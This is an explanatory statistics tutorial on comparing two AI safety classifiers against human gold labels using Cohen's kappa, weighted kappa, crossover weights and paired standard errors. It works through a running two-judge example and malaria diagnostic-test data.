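# Comparing two AI safety classifiers against human labels with weighted kappa

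## What is being compared when two safety classifiers are scored against human labels?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt, or another model's output, and either flags it as harmful or marks it as harmless. Some papers call it a guard model, a guardrail or a judge. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to screen what users type, what the chatbot writes, or both, and researchers use them to count how often a chatbot produces something harmful. The usual way to choose between two classifiers is to run both on items that people have already labeled and see which one agrees more closely with the human labels. Measuring that agreement takes care because a classifier can make two kinds of error, flagging a harmless item or missing a harmful one, and because harmful items are usually few. Weighted kappa, a coefficient from the statistics of medical tests, accounts for both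 problems. It is calculated from simpler quantities, starting with counts of right and wrong verdicts.

Several current classifiers are free to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a piece of content and reasons about how the policy applies to the content, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, labels the user's input and the model's response separately as "safe" or "unsafe". Mistral's Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, answers a yes/no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence.

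The people choosing a safety classifier are often platform engineers, who deploy a company's AI applications. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, describes them as weighing flexibility against reliability and portability. Researchers face the same choice when they use a classifier to measure safety. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran three classifiers on every chatbot response instead of picking one, and counted a response as unsafe when at least two flagged it.

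Published scores often don't settle which of two classifiers to use. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 score of 84.9% on text safety for both its own model and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right. An engineer with one product and one kind of user learns little from a tie averaged over many test sets, and would do better to test both models on items from that product.

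Each item in such a test needs a gold label, D, which is treated as the correct verdict: 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Whether an item is harmful depends on the policy in force. The same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform, as Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* points out. The human labelers and the classifiers should therefore apply the same policy. Otherwise, some apparent errors will only be differences between policies.

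The classifier's verdict also has to be a plain yes or no, and not every classifier gives one. Shieldstral computes a score between 0 and 1, and Calvi and colleagues use 0.5 as the cut-off. Qwen3Guard, another open classifier, has a third label, "controversial". The experiments in *PGuard* (2026) treat that label as unsafe, while Calvi and colleagues average the results of treating it as unsafe and as safe. A lower cut-off generally catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Each side of the comparison is therefore a model with a fixed policy and cut-off.

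### Hits, misses and false alarms

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a pair of classifiers that serves well as a running example. The task was to detect safety violations, and both classifiers, Judge A and Judge B, went through a test set of 1,000 items, 83 of them harmful. Judge A's verdicts came out like this:

| Judge A | Harmful (D = 1) | Harmless (D = 0) | Total |
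|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 hits | 133 false alarms | 196 |
| Not flagged | 20 misses | 784 correct passes | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful item that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. Four rates summarise the table.

- Prevalence (p) is the share of items whose gold label is harmful: 83/1,000, or 0.083. The harmless share is q = 1 − p = 0.917.
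- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 63/83, or 0.759.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless items that it leaves alone: 784/917, or 0.855.
- Flag rate (Q) is the share of all items that it flags: 196/1,000, or 0.196.

Prevalence is a property of the test set, while sensitivity and specificity describe how the classifier performs on harmful and harmless items respectively. The flag rate, Q = p × Se + q × (1 − Sp), depends on all three. In this test set the second term is much the larger. Judge A correctly passes 85.5% of harmless items, but 133 of its 196 flags are still false alarms because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by eleven to one.

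Sensitivity is measured on harmful items and specificity on safe ones. NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 on three general question-answering test sets, assuming that everything in them was safe, and found false-alarm rates of 2.3%, 5.8% and 0.1%, which correspond to specificities of 0.977, 0.942 and 0.999. These tests don't measure sensitivity, because the sets were assumed to contain nothing harmful, and a classifier that never flagged anything would have had a false-alarm rate of zero.

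Judge B flags less than Judge A. The table below compares the two judges and a dummy classifier that flags nothing.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 36 | 83 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Correct passes | 784 | 848 | 917 |
| Sensitivity | 0.759 | 0.566 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.855 | 0.925 | 1 |
| Flag rate | 0.196 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 |

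Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the gold label. B is more accurate than A (0.895 to 0.847), but it catches only 47 of the 83 harmful items, while A catches 63. The dummy catches none and is the most accurate of the three. Any classifier with more false alarms than hits is less accurate than the dummy, however many harmful items it catches, and false alarms can easily outnumber hits when only 8.3% of items are harmful.

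Accuracy has two faults here. It gives full credit for agreement that requires no skill, since a classifier that passes every item would be right about 917 of them. It also counts a missed harmful item and a false alarm as equally bad. Cohen's kappa corrects only the first fault.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen published the coefficient in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two raters who sort the same items into categories. Here one rater is the classifier and the other is the gold label. The definition is

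κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the same as accuracy. Chance agreement is the expected accuracy of a classifier that flags the same share of items, Q, but picks them at random. Such a classifier flags a share Q of both the harmful and the harmless items, so it correctly flags a fraction p × Q of all items and correctly passes a fraction q × (1 − Q).

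For Judge A, with p = 0.083 and Q = 0.196:

chance agreement = 0.083 × 0.196 + 0.917 × 0.804 = 0.016 + 0.737 = 0.754

κ = (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.379

The last figure comes from unrounded values. Out of 1,000 items, random flagging at A's rate would be right about 754 times, and A is right 847 times. A therefore gets 93 more items right than chance, which is 38% of the 246 that a perfect classifier would gain. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement with the gold labels, 0 means no better than random flagging at the same rate, and a negative value means worse. The dummy's kappa is exactly 0 because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.917.

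Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) report a kappa near zero in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, where they ran two classifiers on chatbot responses to Bengali prompts. Gpt-oss-safeguard reached a kappa of 0.667 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 only 0.014. The reference labels came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than from humans, but kappa is calculated the same way. Islam and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch of thresholds. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of responses, about the share that Claude labelled fully harmful, while Claude labelled about 54% either fully or partly harmful.

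A difference in flag rates can lower kappa but cannot by itself bring it to zero, so it can only be part of the explanation. If Llama Guard 4 had flagged 15.4% of the responses, and all of those had been among the ones Claude called unsafe, observed agreement would be about 0.62, chance agreement about 0.48, and kappa about 0.27. The actual kappa of 0.014 is far lower, so Llama Guard 4 must have flagged the responses Claude called unsafe hardly more often than random flagging would have.

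In the running example, the same calculation gives Judge B a kappa of 0.416. B therefore stays ahead of A after the correction for chance, though the dummy is no longer competitive. B's lead may not make it the better classifier, because Cohen's kappa treats false alarms and misses alike. If a classifier had A's two error counts swapped, it would make 20 false alarms and miss 133 of the 196 harmful items. Its kappa would also be 0.379, although few safety teams would consider it interchangeable with A.

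Switching from A to B removes 64 false alarms and adds 16 misses, so it avoids four false alarms for each extra harmful item let through. That may be a good trade on a forum where a false alarm blocks an innocent user and a miss means one more rude comment, but it is a very bad one if the misses are instructions for making weapons. Collot and colleagues, who favour balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), prefer A. Weighted kappa keeps the correction for chance and lets the evaluator state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

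### Two classifiers on the same items

Judge A and Judge B classified the same 1,000 labelled items, which makes this a paired design. If an evaluator had run them on different sets of 1,000 items, some of B's lead could have come from an easier sample. Pairing removes that source of error and requires fewer labels, since each gold label is used to score both classifiers.

Two 2×2 tables, one for each classifier, do not show whether the classifiers fail on the same items. The full record is a table with eight cells, one for each combination of gold label, A's verdict and B's verdict. Each cell count is written as a letter with two digits, using s for harmful items and r for harmless ones. The first digit gives A's verdict and the second B's, with 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass.

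| Gold label | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | s11 | s10 | s01 | s00 | 83 |
| Harmless | r11 | r10 | r01 | r00 | 917 |

Adding cells gives each classifier's own table. A's hits are s11 + s10 = 63, and B's are s11 + s01 = 47. A's false alarms are r11 + r10 = 133, and B's are r11 + r01 = 69. Adding the two rows gives a third table, of A's verdicts against B's, ignoring the gold label. Indira Saravanan and Fraser computed Cohen's kappa on tables like this third one, for each pair of their three classifiers. This kappa measures how alike the classifiers are, so two classifiers that miss the same cases can score very high.

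Addition works in one direction only. Collot and colleagues give each judge's own table but not the overlap between them, and their data are proprietary, so nobody outside can count it. The published totals do set limits. Of the 83 harmful items, the judges must both have flagged at least 27, since 63 + 47 is 27 more than 83, and at most 47, which is all that B caught. Of the 917 harmless items, they may have both flagged anything from none to 69. Once those two numbers are fixed, the other six cells follow. That leaves 21 × 70 = 1,470 different eight-cell tables that fit the published counts equally well. The two extremes look like this:

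| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, largest overlap | 47 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmful, smallest overlap | 27 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmless, largest overlap | 69 | 64 | 0 | 784 |
| Harmless, smallest overlap | 0 | 133 | 69 | 715 |

Each judge's sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and kappa stay the same across all 1,470 tables, and so do the differences between the judges on these measures. But how far to trust those differences varies from table to table. B is right on 48 more items than A, and this gap comes entirely from items on which the judges disagree. With the largest overlap, they disagree on 80 items, of which B gets 64 right and A gets 16. With the smallest, they disagree on 258, of which B gets 153 right and A gets 105. Luck in the draw of items could produce the second split much more easily than the first.

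With the largest possible overlap, A flags everything that B flags, plus other items. With the smallest, each classifier catches harmful items that the other misses, and together they catch all 83, which would be a reason to run both. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording the gold label and both verdicts for each item, then counting the items with each combination.

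## What does weighted kappa measure?

Weighted kappa measures the share of the loss from random flagging that a classifier avoids, given how bad the evaluator considers each kind of error. Let L be the loss from one missed harmful item and L′ the loss from one false alarm. Correct verdicts incur no loss. The losses don't have to be sums of money. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio of the weighted kappa coefficients* (Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad, 2024) gives the example of mammography, where a false alarm leads to a needless biopsy, with its cost, risk and anxiety, and a miss gives a cancer time to spread.

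Only the ratio of the two losses affects the result, so a single number, the weighting index c = L/(L + L′), can represent both. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If one miss is as bad as five false alarms, c is 5/6, or 0.833. In medicine, c is usually above 0.5 for a screening test, whose positive results lead only to further checks, and below 0.5 for a test that leads straight to risky surgery. Similarly, c would be higher for a classifier that sends flagged messages to a human reviewer than for one that closes the user's account.

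### From losses to a coefficient

The expected loss is the average loss per item that the classifier causes. Its misses make up a share p(1 − Se) of all items, and its false alarms a share q(1 − Sp), so

expected loss = p(1 − Se)L + q(1 − Sp)L′

The random loss is what the classifier would cause if it flagged the same share of items, Q, without regard to content. It would then miss a share 1 − Q of the harmful items and flag a share Q of the harmless ones:

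random loss = p(1 − Q)L + qQL′

Weighted kappa is the fraction of the random loss that the classifier avoids:

κ = (random loss − expected loss) / random loss

This simplifies if we treat misses and false alarms separately. Random flagging misses a share p(1 − Q) of all items and the classifier misses p(1 − Se), so the classifier's share is lower by p(Se − Q). Since Q = pSe + q(1 − Sp), the difference Se − Q equals q(Se + Sp − 1). The quantity in brackets is Youden's J, a measure of diagnostic tests from 1950 that is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The classifier therefore misses fewer items than random flagging, by a share pqJ of all items.

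For false alarms, the saving is qQ − q(1 − Sp) = q[Q − (1 − Sp)]. The bracketed term equals pJ, so this saving is also pqJ. The two savings must be equal because the classifier and its random counterpart flag the same number of items. Each extra harmful item the classifier flags replaces a harmless one, which removes one miss and one false alarm.

The total saving is therefore pqJ(L + L′). Dividing both it and the random loss by L + L′ gives the usual formula:

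κ(c) = pqJ / [p(1 − Q)c + qQ(1 − c)]

The table compares each judge's errors in the running example with the errors to expect from flagging the same number of items at random.

| Per 1,000 items | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random flagging at A's rate | 66.7 | 179.7 |
| Judge A | 20 | 133 |
| Errors A avoids | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Random flagging at B's rate | 73.4 | 106.4 |
| Judge B | 36 | 69 |
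| Errors B avoids | 37.4 | 37.4 |

Suppose a miss is as bad as five false alarms, so each miss adds 5 units of loss and each false alarm adds 1. Judge A's loss is 20 × 5 + 133 = 233, and the random loss at its flag rate is 66.7 × 5 + 179.7 = 513. A avoids 280 of those 513 units, so its weighted kappa is 0.546. Judge B's loss is 249 against a random loss of 473, which gives 0.474. A therefore has the higher weighted kappa at this weight, though B has the higher Cohen's kappa.

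A classifier with a positive weighted kappa may still do worse than a rule that ignores content. A positive value shows that the classifier beats random flagging at its own rate, but *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, points out that this random reference can be weaker than the best naive system. For example, when the two errors are equally bad, random flagging at A's rate makes about 246 errors per 1,000 items, while flagging nothing makes 83. The random reference also depends on each classifier's flagging rate, so the classifier with the higher weighted kappa may cause more loss.

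### Two coefficients with one name

Warrens (2011), in *Chance-corrected measures for 2x2 tables that coincide with weighted kappa*, credits this coefficient to Spitzer, Cohen, Fleiss and Endicott in 1967 and to Bloch and Kraemer in 1989. Helena Chmura Kraemer later developed it for evaluating medical tests, and in 1997 Bloch worked out how to compare the coefficients of two tests given to the same patients. Chmura Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda (2002), in *Kappa coefficients in medical research*, call it "an excellent choice, though not a unique one" for measuring validity, meaning how well a yes/no verdict matches the truth.

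Many statistics packages use the name "weighted kappa" for a different statistic. The original kappa counts every disagreement equally. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, generalized it by giving each kind of disagreement its own weight, which allows partial credit. For instance, if labelers sort content as harmless, controversial or harmful, calling a harmful item controversial can count as a smaller error than calling it harmless. Chmura Kraemer and colleagues warn that weighted kappas for more than two categories have serious problems and can give incomplete and possibly misleading information.

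Cohen's weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of weighted observed disagreement to weighted chance disagreement. It equals κ(c) when there are only two categories, misses have weight L, and false alarms have weight L′. Cohen noted that unequal weights for mirror-image errors, such as misses and false alarms, make the coefficient suitable as a measure of validity.

However, the weights that software offers are usually symmetric. The common "linear" and "quadratic" options depend only on how many steps apart two categories are. Harmful and harmless are one step apart in either direction, so both options give a miss and a false alarm the same weight. An engineer who asks for linear or quadratic weights on yes/no labels will get plain Cohen's kappa, even if one error is much worse than the other. Warrens (2014) avoids the confusion by calling the two-category coefficient the "Bloch-Kraemer weighted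 kappa".

### From false alarms only to misses only

At c = 0 misses have no weight, and the formula reduces to

κ(0) = pJ/Q

This is 0.260 for Judge A and 0.351 for Judge B. It is the judge's improvement in precision over random flagging, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Random flagging has a precision equal to the prevalence, 0.083, so the largest possible improvement is 0.917. Judge A's precision is 63/196, or 0.321, which is an improvement of 0.238, or 26% of the maximum. Judge B's precision is 0.405, which gives 35%.

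At c = 1 false alarms have no weight, and

κ(1) = qJ/(1 − Q)

This value, which is 0.700 for judge A and 0.509 for judge B, measures sensitivity relative to chance. A classifier that flags 19.6% of items at random catches, on average, 19.6% of the harmful ones. Judge A catches 75.9%, which is 70% of the way from 19.6% to 100%.

Cohen's kappa is κ(0.5), which is 0.379 for A and 0.416 for B. Warrens proved that a family of measures all become κ(0.5) when corrected for chance. The family includes accuracy and the Dice coefficient, which is another name for F1. For example, judge A's F1 is 0.452, and flagging at random at the same rate would give 0.117. A's score is therefore (0.452 − 0.117)/(1 − 0.117) = 0.379 of the way from chance to a perfect score, which equals its Cohen's kappa. Comparing two classifiers by chance-corrected F1 thus implicitly treats misses and false alarms as equally bad.

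Every other value of κ(c) is a weighted average of the values at the two ends:

κ(c) = [p(1 − Q)c × κ(1) + qQ(1 − c) × κ(0)] / [p(1 − Q)c + qQ(1 − c)]

We can check this by multiplying each end value by its weight, which gives pqJ × c and pqJ × (1 − c). These add up to pqJ, the numerator of the original formula. The weights are the two parts of the random loss, one from misses and one from false alarms, and they can be very unequal even when c is 0.5. For Judge A at c = 0.5, κ(0) has 73% of the weight and κ(1) has 27%, because random flagging at A's rate produces far more false alarms than misses. A's Cohen's kappa of 0.379 is therefore much closer to its κ(0) of 0.260 than to its κ(1) of 0.700.

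The gap between κ(0) and κ(1) depends on the flag rate, Q. If a classifier flags exactly as many items as are harmful (Q = p), then κ(0) = κ(1) = J, and its weighted kappa is the same at every c. Both judges flag more than the harmful share of 8.3%, so their coefficients rise with c. A flags more items than the other judge, and its coefficient rises more steeply.

Some published definitions and formulas for weighted kappa are inconsistent or wrong. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad define L and L′ as above but later swap them, linking L to false positives and L′ to false negatives. One of their formulas for κ(1) also has a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus. The correct denominator is p(1 − Se) + qSp, which equals 1 − Q. With the minus sign, Judge A's κ(1) would be −0.737, which is impossible for a classifier that beats random flagging. Warrens introduces the weight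 as the importance of false negatives relative to false positives, but in the closing discussion κ(1) concerns only false positives. Any formula or program can be checked by entering Judge A's four counts with all the weight on misses, which should give 0.700.

### Where the two judges cross

B leads at c = 0 and A leads at c = 1, so the lead has to change somewhere in between. The weight at which the two coefficients are equal is the crossover weight, c′. It is easiest to find by turning the formula upside down:

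1/κ(c) = c/κ(1) + (1 − c)/κ(0)

The reciprocal of weighted kappa is a straight line in c. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the ranking of two classifiers that both beat chance can switch at most once as c changes. If one of them has the higher kappa at both ends of the range of c, it also has the higher kappa at every weight in between.

For Judge A, the reciprocal falls from 3.846 at c = 0 to 1.428 at c = 1. For Judge B it falls from 2.846 to 1.963. A lower reciprocal means a higher kappa. B's advantage at c = 0 is 1.000 and A's advantage at c = 1 is 0.535. The lines therefore meet at

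c′ = 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.535) = 0.651

At this weight both coefficients are 0.440. Converting c′ back to a ratio of losses gives 0.651/0.349, or about 1.87. Judge A therefore has the higher weighted kappa when a miss counts for more than about 1.87 false alarms.

| How bad is a miss? | c | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses have no weight | 0 | 0.260 | 0.351 |
| One third as bad as a false alarm | 0.25 | 0.309 | 0.381 |
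| Equally bad | 0.5 | 0.379 | 0.416 |
| 1.87 times as bad | 0.651 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 3 times as bad | 0.75 | 0.492 | 0.458 |
| 5 times as bad | 0.833 | 0.546 | 0.474 |
| False alarms have no weight | 1 | 0.700 | 0.509 |

Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad give a formula that finds the crossover directly from sensitivity and specificity. In its shorter form it is

c′ = qΔ₁ / (Δ₁ − pΔ₂)

where Δ₁ = Se_A(1 − Sp_B) − Se_B(1 − Sp_A) and Δ₂ = J_A − J_B. For the two judges, Δ₁ is −0.0250 and Δ₂ is 0.1230, and the result is again 0.651.

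If one classifier has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, it has the higher weighted kappa at every weight c, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose c. If one is more sensitive and the other more specific, their weighted kappas may cross at some c between 0 and 1. If they do, the more sensitive classifier has the higher kappa above that point. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad state this rule correctly in their main text, but the last lines of their proof reverse the direction.

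A crossover is most useful when it falls well outside the range of relative error weights that people disagree about. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad compare two malaria tests on 300 people. Expert microscopy detected 46% of infections and correctly cleared 97% of uninfected people, while a rapid test detected 91% and cleared 86%. The crossover is at 0.19, so microscopy has the higher weighted kappa only if a false positive is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a miss. Few people would weight the errors that way when screening for malaria. For the two judges, the crossover is at 0.651, where a miss is as bad as 1.87 false alarms, and two reasonable safety teams could easily choose weights on opposite sides of it. That crossover is also only an estimate from 83 harmful items, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure.

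### The weight hidden in Youden's J

One value of c makes weighted kappa equal to Youden's J. Setting c = q = 1 − p, so that 1 − c = p, the denominator becomes

p(1 − Q)q + qQp = pq(1 − Q + Q) = pq

and therefore κ(1 − p) = pqJ/pq = J.

In the running example, 1 − p is 0.917, and weighted kappa at that weight is 0.614 for A and 0.491 for B, the same as their values of J. Ranking the judges by J on this test set is therefore the same as ranking them by weighted kappa with a miss counted as 917/83, or about 11, times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it gives the same ranking.

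This explains why Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A although Cohen's kappa favours B. They recommend J for a different reason, which doesn't require weighing misses against false alarms. They use judges to compare how often different chatbots misbehave, and the difference a judge measures between two chatbots is, on average, J times the true difference. If one chatbot breaks the rules 10 percentage points more often than another, Judge A would show a gap of about 6.1 points on average and Judge B a gap of about 4.9, so A is better for this purpose. Collot and colleagues reject Cohen's kappa for this task because it depends on prevalence and because they see no need to correct for chance when the true labels are known. But κ(0.5) and J belong to the same family, and on this test set they differ only in the value of c.

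The identity also explains an example in which Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad compare a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 to one with 0.90 and 0.85. The two tests' weighted kappas cross at c = 0.95, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 for prevalences of 5%, 25%, 50% and 75%. Both tests have a J of 0.75, so their weighted kappas must be equal at c = 1 − p, which is where each crossover occurs. Sensitivity and specificity determine J, but the weight at which weighted kappa equals J changes with prevalence, and so does weighted kappa at any fixed weight.

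### Averaging over unknown costs

Roldán-Nofuentes and Olvera-Porcel (2018), in *Comparison of the Average Kappa Coefficients of Binary Diagnostic Tests*, point out that researchers often don't know enough about a problem to choose a value for c, and that two clinicians may choose different values and reach different conclusions. Their solution is the average kappa coefficient, which requires the evaluator to decide only which kind of error is worse. It is the average of κ(c) over c from 0.5 to 1 if misses are worse, or from 0 to 0.5 if false alarms are worse.

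Since 1/κ(c) is a straight line, the average has an exact formula with a logarithm in it. When misses are worse, it is

[2κ(0)κ(1) / (κ(1) − κ(0))] × ln[(κ(0) + κ(1)) / 2κ(0)]

When false alarms are worse, the part inside the logarithm becomes 2κ(1)/(κ(0) + κ(1)). If κ(0) and κ(1) are equal, both averages are simply J. For the two judges the results are:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms are worse (c from 0 to 0.5) | 0.312 | 0.382 |
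| Misses are worse (c from 0.5 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.459 |

B is ahead if false alarms are worse, and A is ahead if misses are worse.

Medina and Rondón (2025) report both averages in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Concordance of Standardized vs. Non-Standardized Joint Physical Examination*, which compares standardized and routine physical examinations, using ultrasound as the reference, on nearly 1,500 joints in 22 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. For tenderness, the standardized examination had the higher average kappa both with more weight on false positives (0.44 vs. 0.37) and with more weight on false negatives (0.59 vs. 0.45). For swelling, its average was clearly higher only with more weight on false negatives (0.59 vs. 0.37). Doctors who disagree about which error is worse could therefore still agree on the better examination for tenderness, but they might choose differently for swelling.

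The average kappa still assumes something about how bad misses are relative to false alarms. It gives equal weight to every value of c in its half of the range, but equal steps in c change the ratio of losses by very unequal amounts. Half of the range from 0.5 to 1 lies above 0.75, where a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and a fifth of it lies above 0.9, where a miss is more than nine times as bad. The average therefore includes many cases in which false alarms hardly matter compared with misses. It also doesn't suit an evaluator who is unsure which error is worse, since that person's plausible values of c lie on both sides of 0.5.

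Judge A's lead of 0.507 to 0.459 depends on those high weights. Judge B is ahead from 0.5 to the crossover at 0.651, which is 30% of the range, but A's advantage above the crossover is large enough to outweigh B's lead below it. An evaluator who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm, but at most three times as bad, could instead average κ(c) over c from 0.5 to 0.75. Judge B would then lead narrowly, 0.436 to 0.431.

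## How is the difference between two paired kappas tested and estimated?

A weighted kappa calculated from a test set is an estimate. Testing Judge A and Judge B on another 1,000 items from the same source would give somewhat different kappas and might reverse their order. To decide whether one classifier is better, an evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between the two kappas, which is roughly how much that difference would vary from one sample to the next. This standard error depends on how often the two classifiers make errors on the same items, and the judges' published counts don't include that information.

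The two malaria tests from the previous section make a better worked example because all eight cells of their table are available. Batwala, Magnussen and Nuwaha (2010), in *Are rapid diagnostic tests more accurate in diagnosis of plasmodium falciparum malaria*, tested 300 patients with suspected malaria at health centres in Uganda. Each patient's blood for all the tests came from one finger prick, and the gold standard was PCR, which detects the parasite's DNA. The article gives each test's results against PCR, along with two details that show how the two tests' results overlap. Microscopy missed all eight of the infections that the rapid test missed, and 46 of the 47 people with positive expert microscopy were also positive on the rapid test.

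| PCR result | Both positive | Only microscopy positive | Only rapid test positive | Neither positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 41 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 89 |
| Not infected | 5 | 1 | 24 | 181 | 211 |

When a miss and a false positive are equally bad (c = 0.5), kappa is 0.501 for microscopy and 0.723 for the rapid test.

### Why separate intervals are not enough

Two kappas from one sample usually rise and fall together. If a sample happens to contain many heavy infections, which are easy to detect, both tests will look better than they are. Subtracting one kappa from the other cancels some of this shared luck. In terms of variance, which is the square of the standard error,

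Var(κ₁ − κ₂) = Var(κ₁) + Var(κ₂) − 2Cov(κ₁, κ₂)

The covariance in the last term is positive if the two tests tend to be wrong about the same people.

A common shortcut is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each kappa and see whether the two overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. With ordinary intervals, a gap between them always means the difference is statistically significant, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. But the difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap.

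In the malaria data at c = 0.4, where a false positive is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, the interval for microscopy's kappa runs from 0.434 to 0.652, and the rapid test's runs from 0.615 to 0.788. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference (microscopy minus rapid test) runs from −0.283 to −0.034, which excludes zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that reading overlapping error bars by eye doesn't show which system is best, and recommends intervals on the differences instead.

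Ignoring the correlation between two paired kappas can hide a real difference. Cao, Sen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing agreement with multiple raters on correlated kappa statistics*, simulated a related problem in which many raters classify the same subjects under two conditions. When the two kappas were equal, a test that ignored the correlation found a difference in 0.6% to 4.5% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%. This made it less likely to detect real differences. With 30 raters, 40 subjects and true kappas of 0.85 and 0.81, it detected the difference 20% of the time, compared with 40% for a test that allowed for the correlation. Part of that gain came from the second test's false positive rate of 6.7%, which was above the intended 5%.

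### Bloch's test and the Wald interval

Bloch's 1997 test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (κ₁ − κ₂) / √[Var(κ₁) + Var(κ₂) − 2Cov(κ₁, κ₂)]

If the two kappas are equal in the population the items came from, and the sample is large, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. It then falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a value outside that range is evidence that the population kappas differ.

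The Wald interval uses the same ingredients:

(κ₁ − κ₂) ± 1.96 × standard error of the difference

Over many repeated large samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The test and the interval always agree, because z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 exactly when the interval excludes zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the two therefore share the same weaknesses, especially in small samples. The interval is more useful to an evaluator because it also gives a range for the size of the difference.

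The standard error is the hard part. Bloch derived the variances and the covariance from the eight cells, but the full formulas are long. You can do an equivalent calculation item by item in a spreadsheet.

For accuracy, the item-by-item calculation is simple. Bowyer and colleagues describe the usual method for paired data: subtract one model's score from the other's on each item, take the standard deviation of these differences, and divide by the square root of the number of items. Kappa isn't an average of item scores, so this method doesn't apply directly. In a large sample, however, kappa behaves almost like an average of the following quantity, which measures how strongly each item pulls a classifier's kappa up or down:

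φ = −(1/B) × [(a − A) − (1 − κ) × ((c − Q)(D − p) + (1 − c − p)(T − Q))]

Here the losses are scaled to add up to 1, so a miss costs c and a false alarm costs 1 − c. The symbols that vary from item to item are:

- a, the loss from the classifier's verdict on this item, which is 0 if the verdict is correct
- D, the gold label
- T, the classifier's verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass

A and B are the expected loss and the random loss. Like p, Q and κ, they are the same for all items.

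The term a − A is the item's loss minus the average loss, so an item with an above-average loss lowers kappa. The remaining terms account for the item's effect on the random loss, which is the benchmark for kappa. One more harmful item raises the prevalence p, and one more flag raises the flag rate Q. The random loss is B = cp + (1 − c)Q − pQ, so it changes by c − Q per unit of prevalence and by 1 − c − p per unit of flag rate. These are the two multipliers in the formula.

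Once each item has a φ for each classifier,

standard error of the difference = standard deviation of (φ₁ − φ₂) / √n

The covariance needs no separate calculation because the subtraction takes place within each item.

### The malaria tests worked through

With c = 0.5, a miss and a false positive each have a loss of 0.5. Microscopy missed 48 cases and gave 6 false positives among 300 people, so its expected loss is A = 0.5 × 54/300 = 0.090. Its random loss is B = 0.180 and its flag rate is Q = 47/300 = 0.157. The prevalence is 89/300 = 0.297.

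Take an infected person whom microscopy missed. For this person a = 0.5, D = 1 and T = 0, so

φ = −(1/0.180) × [0.410 − 0.499 × (0.343 × 0.703 + 0.203 × (−0.157))] = −1.69

The rapid test detected 40 of these people. Its values are A = 0.062, B = 0.223 and Q = 0.367, and the same formula gives each of the 40 a φ of 0.55. The difference in φ, microscopy minus rapid test, is −2.25. The table gives the values for all eight kinds of person.

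| PCR | Microscopy | Rapid test | People | φ, microscopy | φ, rapid test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | + | + | 41 | 1.64 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Infected | + | − | 0 | 1.64 | −1.94 | 3.59 |
| Infected | − | + | 40 | −1.69 | 0.55 | −2.25 |
| Infected | − | − | 8 | −1.69 | −1.94 | 0.25 |
| Not infected | + | + | 5 | −2.08 | −1.86 | −0.23 |
| Not infected | + | − | 1 | −2.08 | 0.14 | −2.22 |
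| Not infected | − | + | 24 | 0.13 | −1.86 | 1.98 |
| Not infected | − | − | 181 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.01 |

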